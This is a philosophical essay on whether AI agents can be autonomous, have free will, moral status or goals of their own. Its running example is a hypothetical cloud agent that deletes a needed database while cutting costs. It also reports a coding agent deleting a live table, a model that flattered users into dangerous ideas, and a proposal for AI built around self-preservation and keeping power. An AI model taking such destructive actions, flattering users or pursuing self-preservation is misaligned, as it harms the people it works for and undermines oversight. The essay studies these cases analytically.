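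Second-order states are hard to detect in people too. In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman draws on Daniel Dennett's point that competing descriptions of someone's beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, so it is unclear what behaviour would be evidence of a second-order state. Asking people may not help, because psychological research suggests they lack introspective access to their own mental processes. Still, each of us has some reason to think other people's minds work roughly like our own, because we are similar in other ways. That reason is much weaker for a machine that learned to talk about its motives from text people wrote.

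An AI system may still meet the conditions that remain unclear. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) observes that AI agents are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally understood them, and takes this to suggest that they lack genuine agency. The observation is a reason to doubt that they have it, but doesn't show that they lack it. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) instead treats autonomy as a matter of observable behaviour, whether or not a machine is conscious or thinks. This makes autonomy much easier to test, but it can't answer Frankfurt's question, because a wanton and a person who fully endorses their desires might behave in exactly the same way for hours.

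### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

Many people fear that an autonomous machine would ignore human interests. Hooker and Kim (2019) reply in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that such a machine would be merely independent. Their argument, which builds on Kant, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
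2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

To explain the first premise, Hooker and Kim compare a hiccup with holding one's breath to stop it. Both have physical causes, but only holding one's breath can also be explained by the person's reasons. The reasons can be bad, as long as they are coherent enough to explain what the person did.

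The argument depends mainly on the third premise, that if certain reasons justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone else who has them. If I lie because it is convenient, I am committed to everyone lying when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies and lying would be pointless, so my reason is self-defeating and fails the test. The test doesn't forbid all lies. The office workers who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank was hiding pass it, because their aim was to avoid giving her away, and they would still achieve that if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

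A similar argument applies to interfering with other agents' plans. If my reasons justify overriding your choices, they would also justify you in overriding mine, so I would be deciding not to do what I have decided to do. Hooker and Kim allow some exceptions, such as a robot pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car the pedestrian hasn't seen, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if the road was clear.

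A machine that met this standard would have to produce reasons for its actions and test them. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. The ambulance would need to work out that drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance did this. It would also have to state its real reason, since an instruction that mentioned only one route at one time of day would pass the test too easily. A neural network's output isn't enough, because it causes the machine's behaviour but isn't a reason for it. Hooker and Kim call building such a machine "an extremely daunting challenge" and don't claim that anyone should try.

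The argument's weakest point is the word "coherent". If a con artist tells a pensioner that an investment is safe to get the pensioner's money, that motive explains the lie. The con artist's reasons may fail when generalized to everyone, but the second premise requires only enough coherence to explain the action, while the third requires much more. One can also doubt that accepting a reason for oneself means choosing that others act on it. A chess player can see that her opponent has excellent reasons to attack her king without deciding that he should.

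Frankfurt denies that immorality is a failure of reason. He says that we respond to sinners differently than to fools, and that moral conduct is supposed to reveal what sort of person someone is, while skill at avoiding contradictions doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy also holds that people can govern themselves without being able to tell right from wrong. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* is closer to Hooker and Kim because it makes self-government depend on a capacity to govern oneself well, though someone can have that capacity without using it.

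Hooker and Kim's account makes it hard to explain why wrongdoers deserve blame. If unethical behaviour is never action, a con artist's fraud is something like a hiccup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* says that Kant avoided a similar result by supposing that wrongdoers make an "ungrounded choice" to defy their own reason. Hooker and Kim could say instead that the con artist had the capacity for autonomous action and failed to use it. But then a machine with the same capacity could also fail to use it, and could deceive people. They could preserve their conclusion by calling a machine truly autonomous only if it never fails in this way, but then nobody could know that a machine was truly autonomous without first establishing that it would always behave ethically.

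A machine could pass the tests and still do damage. Suppose the firm's agent followed the principle of deleting anything unused for forty days to save money, and so deleted the database. Every firm could follow this principle and still save money. The deletion interfered with the firm's plan to file its taxes, but Hooker and Kim's rule forbids only interference that the agent is rationally bound to expect. If the agent had no good reason to suspect that the records mattered, it may have done nothing unethical by their standard, even though it destroyed records the firm needed.

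### Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy

People sometimes argue that autonomous machines should have legal rights because autonomy is part of why humans have them. An Australian court's 2021 decision to recognize an AI system as an inventor prompted Savulescu, Chia, Beck and Paterson to examine this argument in *Autonomous AI* (2023). They propose that Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy are separate concepts, and that the law should reflect this difference in how it treats AI systems.

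Person Autonomy corresponds roughly to self-government, and Machine Autonomy to operational autonomy. The case for human rights draws on people's ability to direct their own lives, so Person Autonomy is the kind that bears on rights. Treating Machine Autonomy as a ground for rights would change the meaning of "autonomy" halfway through the argument.

This objection doesn't prove that no machine could have Person Autonomy, because a concept's name doesn't determine what falls under it. If Person Autonomy consists in meeting conditions such as Frankfurt's or Christman's, a machine that met them would have it. A machine without Person Autonomy could still have some legal rights. The law lets companies own property and sue because these powers are useful, and it doesn't require companies to reflect on their desires.

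## Autonomy as a matter of function and degree

Functionalists define a mental capacity by what it does, as most people define a pump. An artificial heart really pumps blood, even though it was made in a factory. If autonomy consists of functions such as pursuing goals, learning from mistakes and planning ahead, then a machine that performs some of them has some autonomy, and there is no further question of whether that autonomy is real.

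The best argument for this view starts with people. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out autonomy, people wouldn't have it either. Their autonomy must therefore come from the way their parts work together, and a machine's parts might work together in a similar way. People also develop autonomy gradually. A toddler can go after a toy and a ten-year-old can plan a weekend, but autonomy doesn't start at any particular age in between, so it would be odd if machines had to have all of it or none.

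This argument supports the possibility claim. Anyone who thinks that some machines already have some autonomy also needs a way of telling which ones.

### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett proposed the best-known way of treating a system as an agent, which he called the intentional stance. Suppose someone playing chess against a computer wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would calculate what the electricity in its circuits will do. From the design stance, the player would study the program and assume that it works as intended. Both would take far too long during a game. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and looks for the move such an opponent would make, which is quicker.

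Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way has beliefs and desires. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that this makes the question pragmatic, so we can answer it without finding out whether the object "really" has beliefs. The firm's cloud agent does well by this standard. Someone who knew only that it was trying to cut the bill and that it believed the database was unused could have predicted the deletion, which nobody could have done by working through the model's arithmetic by hand.

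The standard may be too generous, because Dennett takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that such a description is worth having when it unites behaviours that a list of mechanisms would not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiologist who listed the mechanisms would find nothing common to these behaviours that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, whereas saying that the animal is looking for food unites them. A thermostat has only one mechanism, so there is nothing for talk of its wants to unite. The case for describing the cloud agent this way is much stronger. Reading usage logs, shrinking a server and deleting a database are all ways of cutting the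 bill, but little in the model's arithmetic sets them apart as a group from writing a poem.

### Choosing a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) use three criteria for agents. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They add that whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

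The manager sees only the cloud agent's actions and the bill. At that level the agent is autonomous, because it keeps acting all weekend after a single instruction, and adaptable, because it stops trying a command that has failed. An engineer who inspects the software sees the harness feed text to the model before every step, so each change of state has a stimulus. The engineer also sees that the model's parameters stay the same throughout. At the engineer's level, the agent is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

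Both descriptions are accurate, and people who agree on a level can check the answer. But people may have good reasons to prefer different levels. Floridi and Sanders think an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, because its actions can respect or violate a moral threshold. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies that if an agent can't modify the table that controls it, it isn't a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. The three criteria can't settle which level is right for questions about responsibility. On this account, "the agent is autonomous" is incomplete until someone specifies a level, just as "the house is on the left" is incomplete without a direction of travel.

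### Five scales of agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* places each system on five scales, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

The most basic scale is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and keeps to it despite disturbances, so that attributing a goal to it helps people predict or understand it. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed, because it does not maintain any such state. A highly goal-directed system represents how good various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the best expected result. A commuter who heads for the old office a week after the firm has moved is instead acting out of habit.

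Dung uses "autonomy" for only one of the scales. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without a prompt, and highly autonomous, like a cat, if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what was built in. Efficacy, another scale, is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system has none if a person must carry out its suggestions, a little if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and a lot if it acts on its own in the physical world.

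Planning requires a system to have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Intentionality, the most demanding scale, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that an agent has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. The beliefs can't be tied to a single goal. An agent that knows where the tax records are should be able to use that knowledge either to delete or to protect them.

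Dung discusses chess engines and plain language models but not thermostats or coding agents. The table applies the definitions to three kinds of machine.

| Scale | Thermostat | Chess engine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: it keeps a room warm, but a mechanical description predicts it just as well | Present, and arguably high if it compares the positions its moves could lead to | Present, though it may weigh outcomes or follow learned habits |
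| Autonomy | Minimal: it reacts to the cold unprompted but learns nothing | Little or none: it waits for each move | Varies: it usually waits for a task, but a timer or an alert could start it |
| Efficacy | High, taken literally: it heats a house with no help | None if a person moves the pieces, low on a virtual board | None if a person must run its code, low under supervision, higher alone |
| Planning | None | Many moves ahead, but only learned planning counts | Long chains of steps, within the limits of its memory |
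| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear: it can write about its reasons, but may not be reflecting on them |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. If a thermostat has a goal, a supervised coding agent doesn't have more agency overall than the thermostat, because the thermostat needs no supervisor and so scores higher on one scale. This result is a fair warning against overall rankings, even though it sounds absurd. If the thermostat has no goal, it scores zero on every scale, because Dung makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for all the other scales. All its scores therefore depend on a borderline judgment about whether it has a goal.

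According to Dung, a plain language model has no autonomy or efficacy, but it gains both when engineers give it tools and a timer. A coding agent's planning and intentionality depend more on what the model can do than on these additions.

Functionalists also have to decide which functions to include. *The Embodied Hijack* lists five forms of agency and concludes that conversational language models have some of them, such as goal-directed problem-solving, but lack others, such as biological self-maintenance. Dung's scales do not measure self-maintenance separately. Dung defends the scales mainly as useful for comparing systems, which is reasonable, but someone with a different purpose could defend a different list in the same way.

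### Free will in a functional sense

Philosophers often treat free will as a requirement for moral responsibility. List argues that an AI system could have it by meeting three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

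The second condition looks hard for a computer to meet. If we knew the exact state of every circuit running the cloud agent, we might find that only one next step was possible. List replies that what matters is which steps are possible at the level of agency. If we know only that the agent wants a lower bill and believes that three databases cost too much, it might delete one, shrink another or ask the manager. List thinks the same is true of people, whose brains may also be deterministic.

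The third condition is that the agent's belief that the database was unused made the difference, meaning that the agent wouldn't have deleted the database without that belief and would still have deleted it in similar circumstances with that belief.

Almost any device would meet these conditions if it only had to be describable as making choices. List therefore attributes free will only where describing a system as making choices explains it better than a description that leaves choices out. Thermostats and chess computers fail this test, because a rule for how each state leads to the next explains them equally well. Whether chess computers fail is debatable, since List acknowledges in a footnote that it may be impossible to state the rule without mentioning which positions the computer rates as good. Dennett and Dung also both credit chess computers with goals.

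List doesn't test any particular AI system against all three conditions. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, did so in 2025 for two agents built on language models. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, one was Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the other was "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. Martela concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions and that the result applies broadly to current agents of this kind.

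Martela's main evidence is that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict what they will do. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, this outside view has to be enough because Martela thinks we can never really observe anything from the inside.

Voyager's behaviour gives the claim some support. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it sets its own goals, plans how to reach them, writes code to carry out the plans and reflects on past attempts. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* says that it also keeps a library of skills, which it refines through experiments it chooses. This is good evidence that Voyager pursues goals, and some evidence that its plans affect its actions.

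Voyager is weaker evidence that we *need* to assume free will. Engineers wrote the loop in which it proposes a goal, attempts it and reviews the result, and someone who knew the loop might explain much of Voyager's behaviour without mentioning free choice. To show that the assumption is necessary, someone would have to compare predictions made with and without it, perhaps using the numerical measures of goal-directedness that researchers have proposed. The drone does whatever its author imagines, so it can support only the possibility claim and can't provide evidence about an existing system.

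Even if Voyager meets all three conditions, it may not be self-governing, because none of them requires a system to endorse its goals or to have goals that are its own. Martela calls free will in this sense necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and List says a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought.

Some critics think people mean more than this by free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* separates functional autonomy from free will that involves consciousness, and cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate matter. The research is awkward for List, who defends the three conditions partly by appealing to common sense, but it doesn't show that any machine lacks the capacities those conditions describe.

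### Useful descriptions and true ones

Critics argue that it may be useful to say an AI agent wants to cut the bill, even though there is only a program producing text. Similarly, navigators can work out where they are by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere.

Dennett would answer that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so no hidden fact could make a successful description false. Dung accepts this for minimal goal-directedness, and adds that the patterns in a system's behaviour exist objectively, not only relative to an interpreter.

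In reply, List concedes more to the critics. The success of an explanation can be evidence that a system has goals even if having goals consists in something else, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. List also points out that we can describe one machine accurately at several levels. A computer running a spreadsheet is also moving electricity through chips, and both descriptions are true. The comparison with the navigators fails because astronomers' better account of the stars contradicts the turning sphere, while an account of a model's arithmetic doesn't contradict the claim that the agent is trying to cut a bill.

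Functionalists can also appeal to a system's internal states. On the view that *Instrumental Robots* describes, a system has intentions if some of its states depict how things are, others specify how things should be, and it acts when the two don't match. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero plausibly has states of the first kind, because they change with the position on the board. List cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and times. The appeal to internal states is the functionalist's strongest reply, because researchers can find evidence that a system has them, and the claim that it does can be false even if describing the system that way is useful.

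Behaviour alone can't establish such a claim, since a machine could in principle produce the right behaviour from an enormous lookup table. Behaviour can also fit more than one motive. Kant's shopkeeper could charge fair prices out of duty or self-interest, and a year of sensible savings might not reveal whether an agent is trying to cut costs or to please whoever reads its reports. *Interrogating artificial agency* concludes that anyone judging whether a system is an agent must consider both its architecture and its behaviour.

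### Moral status without consciousness

If a machine can have desires in the functional sense, people might be able to wrong it by frustrating them. Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally for their own sake by around 2035. They give two separate arguments, one from consciousness and one from what they call robust agency. The second has two premises:

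1. Robust agency is enough for a being to matter morally for its own sake.
2. Certain forms of planning, reasoning or choosing actions are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will soon have them.

Long and colleagues claim only that both premises have a realistic chance of being true. They describe three levels of robust agency, each with its own link to morality. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, so its life may go better or worse as its desires are satisfied or frustrated. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own desires, which makes them its own in a further sense, much as Frankfurt proposed. A rational agent can also judge whether its attitudes are justified and adopt principles of conduct. It could then make agreements with others, and Kantians may think it deserves respect.

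The first of these links is the most surprising, because it implies that something could be harmed without feeling anything. Its defenders point to the dead. Suppose a dying woman asks her son to burn her letters, and he sells them after the funeral. Some philosophers think he has harmed her, even though she will never know.

To support the second premise, Long and colleagues cite the abilities of agents such as Voyager. They claim only that the technology to create some of the key properties of robust agency already exists, not that these agents have robust agency.

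The main objection is that nothing matters morally for its own sake unless it is conscious. Many philosophers believe this, and Long and colleagues admit that their argument from agency rests on a more controversial basis than their argument from consciousness. On this view, if the cloud agent is not conscious, nothing can go badly for it, even if someone blocks all its plans. The example of the letters is of limited help here, because the woman was conscious when she formed her wish. Someone could accept that her son harmed her and still deny that anyone could harm a machine that had never felt anything.

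Dung describes a possible middle position on which having goals isn't enough for moral status, because the goals need not matter to the system in a morally relevant way. But if a system can reflect on its interests and endorse them, it adopts an attitude of care towards them, and they might then start to matter morally. Critics can reply that endorsement without feeling isn't really care.

A different objection concerns agency itself. Long and colleagues note that, on some views, beliefs and desires have to involve conscious feelings. If so, a system without consciousness couldn't have robust agency, and the argument from agency would depend on whether the system is conscious.

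Showing that either objection is probably right would not be enough to defeat the argument. Long and colleagues ask companies only to take modest precautions, such as assessing their systems and preparing policies, and they think a realistic chance of moral status justifies these. Critics would need to show that the chance is negligible or that the precautions' drawbacks are too great. The second reply has some force, since Long and colleagues warn that caring for machines that don't matter could do grave harm to people and animals.

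## Whether goals given by designers can be a system's own

A human bookkeeper asked to cut the firm's cloud bill over the weekend would work towards the firm's goal but still have goals of her own, such as getting paid and getting home for dinner. The cloud agent has no such goals to return to. It does nothing without an instruction, and it follows instructions only because its developers trained it to. All its goals therefore seem to be derived. A functionalist can argue that the agent really is pursuing a lower bill, but that doesn't settle whether the goal is the agent's own.

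### Human goals in the design

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that such goals are ours. Popa accepts that AI systems are more than tools like hammers, because a system that learns can find its own ways to reach a goal and even set itself new ones. This gives it what Popa calls minimal agency. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Even a minimal agent acts according to some goal or norm.
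2. An AI system's main goals come from the people who designed it, and any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve these.
3. An AI system's agency therefore depends on human goals.
4. Since people set the goals, only people are morally responsible for what the system does.

Popa's main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. If a user writes something ambiguous, the app may overestimate the risk of self-harm and urge the user to get help. This mistake is sensible because the designers wanted people to seek help. The app's inner workings can't explain why it is sensible.

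Popa uses the argument to answer Andreas Matthias, who claimed in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody fully controls what they learn. In one of Matthias's examples, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment, which nobody programmed it to do, and injures a child. Popa replies that the designers built the robot to entertain children and should have tested for this danger, because entertaining children shouldn't harm their health. Even when nobody can follow a machine's calculations, people can usually find out what it is for. Others may share the responsibility, such as a doctor who judged the app suitable for a particular patient.

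Popa's conclusion about responsibility is plausible, but it doesn't depend on whether the system's goals are its own. An owner may be to blame when their dog bites someone, even though the dog had its own reasons for biting. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that a designer keeps strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can learn and modify all its own rules. So the designers' responsibility for a system doesn't show that its goals belong to them.

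The claim about goals is harder to defend. Farmers have bred dairy cows for milk for thousands of years, but a cow's hunger is still its own. Popa would say that animals have biological goals such as survival, whereas artificial organisms would serve a research project even if they could reproduce, since scientists might choose reproduction because it is cheaper than building each generation from scratch. That may well be why the organisms exist, but they could still have goals of their own, as the cow does. To show that a machine's goals belong only to its designers, Popa needs a reason to think that the machine has nothing like the cow's hunger.

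### Having something to lose

Some philosophers of biology offer such a reason. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) starts from Kant's remark that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. For example, a tree's trunk grows the leaves that feed it. The parts of a machine also work together, but for a purpose outside the machine. The philosopher Hans Jonas added that an organism survives only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of. It will die if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it before anyone gives it a job. On this view, even a bacterium has something at stake when it swims away from a harmful chemical.

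Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana called this kind of organization autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the parts that carry out those processes, and so keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Later writers added to this definition, as Tomczyk (2024) describes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, the ability of a system to change its behaviour to stay in existence, because a system could produce itself but have no way to respond when conditions got worse. With Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde, he proposed that an agent must define itself as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that come from its own conditions of survival. A Parkinson's tremor comes from within the person, but it isn't an action because it serves no such norm. More recently,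 Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary patterns that constrain behaviour and connect, through chains of means and ends, to maintaining an animal's whole way of sensing and moving.

The cloud agent doesn't come close to meeting these conditions. Technicians replace its servers, somebody else pays for the electricity, and deleting the wrong database does it no harm. If the firm stopped the agent for a month and restarted it from the same files, it would carry on as before, whereas a bookkeeper would die if their metabolism stopped for that long.

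A developer might try to give a machine a stake by telling it to survive. *Human Simulation Computation* (2026) proposes an AI system whose primary objective is to maintain and enhance its own ability to exist and operate, for instance by preserving power and avoiding damage. But if a developer replaced that objective with another, the system could run just as well until something broke. An organism can't replace self-maintenance with a different project in this way, because it must maintain itself to stay alive and pursue any project.

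Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose that an agent should value "empowerment", roughly how much its actions can affect what its sensors later register. A robot with a flat battery can't affect anything, so a robot that valued empowerment would have a reason to recharge even if nobody had specified recharging as a goal. They also want the agent's existence to be precarious, so that it has something to lose. Popa could object that engineers would still have chosen empowerment as the robot's goal. For the biological view, it matters more whether the robot would really perish if it failed. Tomczyk thinks that such a system wouldn't have to be biologically alive, but that its designers would have to leave much of its self-production and self-maintenance to the system.

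One problem with the biological view is that the original theory of autopoiesis, as *Living systems* points out, treats life as a natural phenomenon without goals or purposes. If so, chemistry explains why a bacterium swims, and we add the idea that it has something at stake. Weber and Varela reply, following Jonas, that we know purposes are real because we experience our own wish to go on living and can recognize the same struggle in other creatures. This is a good reply for people but a less convincing one for bacteria.

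The other problem is that many human goals, such as Tomczyk's examples of writing a book and voting, have little to do with staying alive. Some people even die for a cause, and it is still their own. Defenders of the biological view can say that only a creature with something to lose could have come to care about a cause. That may be true, but it explains how caring begins, and we still need an account of which goals belong to the one who cares. The bacterium has a stake in staying alive but doesn't govern itself by reasons at all.

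### The goddess and the zygote

People don't choose their genes or upbringing, so their goals also come from outside. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a stronger case, in which someone designs a human being as deliberately as any machine. His story, which Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, takes place in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote, or fertilized egg, would grow into a person who will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act is best, and does it, as Diana planned.

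Mele's zygote argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

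Philosophers use such arguments against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Mele is undecided about whether this one succeeds. A similar argument counts against the view that a machine's goals can't be its own because someone designed it. If Diana's design means that Ernie's goals aren't his, and her design isn't relevantly different from ordinary genes and upbringing, then our goals aren't ours either.

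De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, sort the replies into two kinds. A hard-line reply says that Ernie is responsible even though Diana designed him. A soft-line reply says that he isn't, because of some difference between him and the rest of us. The hard-line reply implies that having a designer doesn't prevent a machine, or anyone else, from being responsible. On the soft-line reply, whether a machine can be responsible depends on what the difference is.

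Fischer takes the hard line. Suppose Mary and her partner John conceive Ernie by accident while using contraception. The accident surely has no bearing on whether he is responsible for something he does at thirty. Now suppose that they wanted a child, or that they hoped for a child who would do this very thing. Fischer can't see how their intentions could matter so many years later, and he then replaces the couple with the goddess Diana. People tend to conclude that Ernie is responsible if they start with the accident, and that he isn't if they start with Diana. Fischer calls this a stalemate and claims only that the zygote argument gives no strong reason to reject compatibilism. Even a stalemate is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss a machine's goals merely because a company intended them.

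One possible difference between Ernie and a machine is how well the designer can predict what it will do. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried about what Ernie will do if she has really given him free will. AI developers have plenty of reason to worry, because they often can't predict what their systems will do, but this unpredictability doesn't show that the systems are free. De Marco and Cyr describe manipulation cases in which there is a small chance that the victim will faint instead of acting, and the victim still doesn't seem responsible.

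Mickelson argues that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself, rather than because of determinism. This explanation is consistent, but no one else created themselves either. If freedom requires self-creation, both people and machines lack it, so the requirement doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### Whether the past matters

In another of Mele's stories, Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Beth, an equally talented philosopher, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed to give her Ann's values. Beth now works long hours, enjoys them, and approves of them whenever she reflects on her life.

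On a historical account such as Mele's, Beth isn't autonomous, because of how she acquired her values. On a structural account, only her present psychology matters, so she is as autonomous as Ann. On Frankfurt's structural account, people are free if they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by.

Historical accounts can apply even when no one has manipulated the agent. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman who kills her neighbour after a strange electromagnetic storm changes her character overnight. No one designed the change, so anyone who thinks she isn't responsible must have a reason other than a designer's involvement.

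Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's historical account to machines. Critics of robot responsibility usually name an ability that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming that engineers have already succeeded, so that robots are conscious, have emotions and can reflect on their values. They then argue:

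1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent doesn't hold a value autonomously if it can't get rid of the value and didn't arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs some built-in value, such as a reward function to maximize, or it won't do anything, including learn.
4. The robot can't get rid of this value, and its engineers put it there.
5. Therefore, the robot isn't autonomous or responsible when it acts on this value.

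They anticipate the reply about genes and upbringing. They say that only some kinds of outside causes undermine autonomy, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. They imagine a soldier whose tyrannical father raised him to value war. After years of killing for money, he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

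However, babies are also born with some values they can't get rid of, such as an aversion to pain, and most of us think an adult who goes to the dentist to stop a toothache is acting autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä can't say the baby is different because no engineer was involved, since they accept that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. They could say that people can revise enough of their other values to make up for the fixed ones. That is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on how much a particular robot can revise its values, and engineers might be able to change that.

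Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, defends a position between the two accounts. Cyr argues that when children first become responsible for anything, they act from a character they got by luck, and that if they can be responsible anyway, so can Beth. But Cyr holds that Beth is less responsible than Ann, because she had less control over becoming who she is now, and that her responsibility can grow as she reflects on her new values and reshapes them. Mele replies that even small children have had some control over their values, by learning from what happens when they act, while Beth had none over hers.

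On Cyr's view, a newly trained AI model is at best like Beth on the morning after the brainwashing. The cloud agent stays close to that state because it starts each job from the same model. An agent that could learn from its past work and change its own dispositions might gradually acquire the right kind of history. Fischer also accepts that history matters. Mele proposes a negative condition, which rules out the wrong kind of past, but in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) Fischer prefers a positive one, which requires the right kind. A system with hardly any past might satisfy a negative condition but would fail a positive one.

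Most of these arguments are about responsibility, and they may not carry over to autonomy. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that manipulated people seem excused because they have lost their autonomy, but that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If so, Beth could be fully responsible for working late even though the goal was not her own.

### Instructions, training and unforeseen subgoals

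The manager's instruction to cut the bill is the clearest case of a borrowed goal. Even a structural account gives little reason to call that goal the agent's own. If the manager had asked the agent to spend more on backups, it would probably have worked just as hard at that, which suggests it isn't strongly committed to either goal.

A disposition that comes from training, as a preference for cautious plans in every job might, is a better candidate because it remains when the instructions change. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) says that people still set the goals in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from the resulting scores. Hakli and Mäkelä similarly treat the reward function as the robot's deepest value. Both descriptions are misleading for language models. During training, software uses the scores to adjust the model's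 parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When the firm later uses the model, there is usually no score for it to pursue. It has only the tendencies that training produced, which may not be the ones the developers wanted.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter its users because positive responses earned rewards, and encouraged some of them to pursue dangerous ideas. Strictly speaking, flattery wasn't a derived goal, because nobody trained the model to flatter people. But an accident of training doesn't make a goal the system's own, just as the storm didn't make Natalie's new values hers. On a structural account, we would have to ask whether the model endorses flattery, but training also shaped whatever the model would use to answer that question.

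The timing of training also matters. A model's original training resembles Diana's work on the zygote, because there are no earlier values to override. Retraining a model that already has settled dispositions is closer to what the dean did to Beth, provided those dispositions were the model's own.

People disagree most about subgoals that nobody specified. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes comments on both sides. One discusses a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database as part of a checklist it had written for itself. The agent may have been serving a human purpose, such as moving the data to a new system, but the comment calls the deletion "still an AI goal". Another comment attributes harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denies that AI has goals of its own. *How to Count AIs* agrees with the first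 comment, saying that AI agents already "promote goals of their own".

A subgoal can't become the system's own just because nobody foresaw it. If a more experienced manager had guessed on Friday that the agent would delete an idle database, the agent would have been the same. We can learn from people's surprise what they knew, and sometimes that they should have been more careful.

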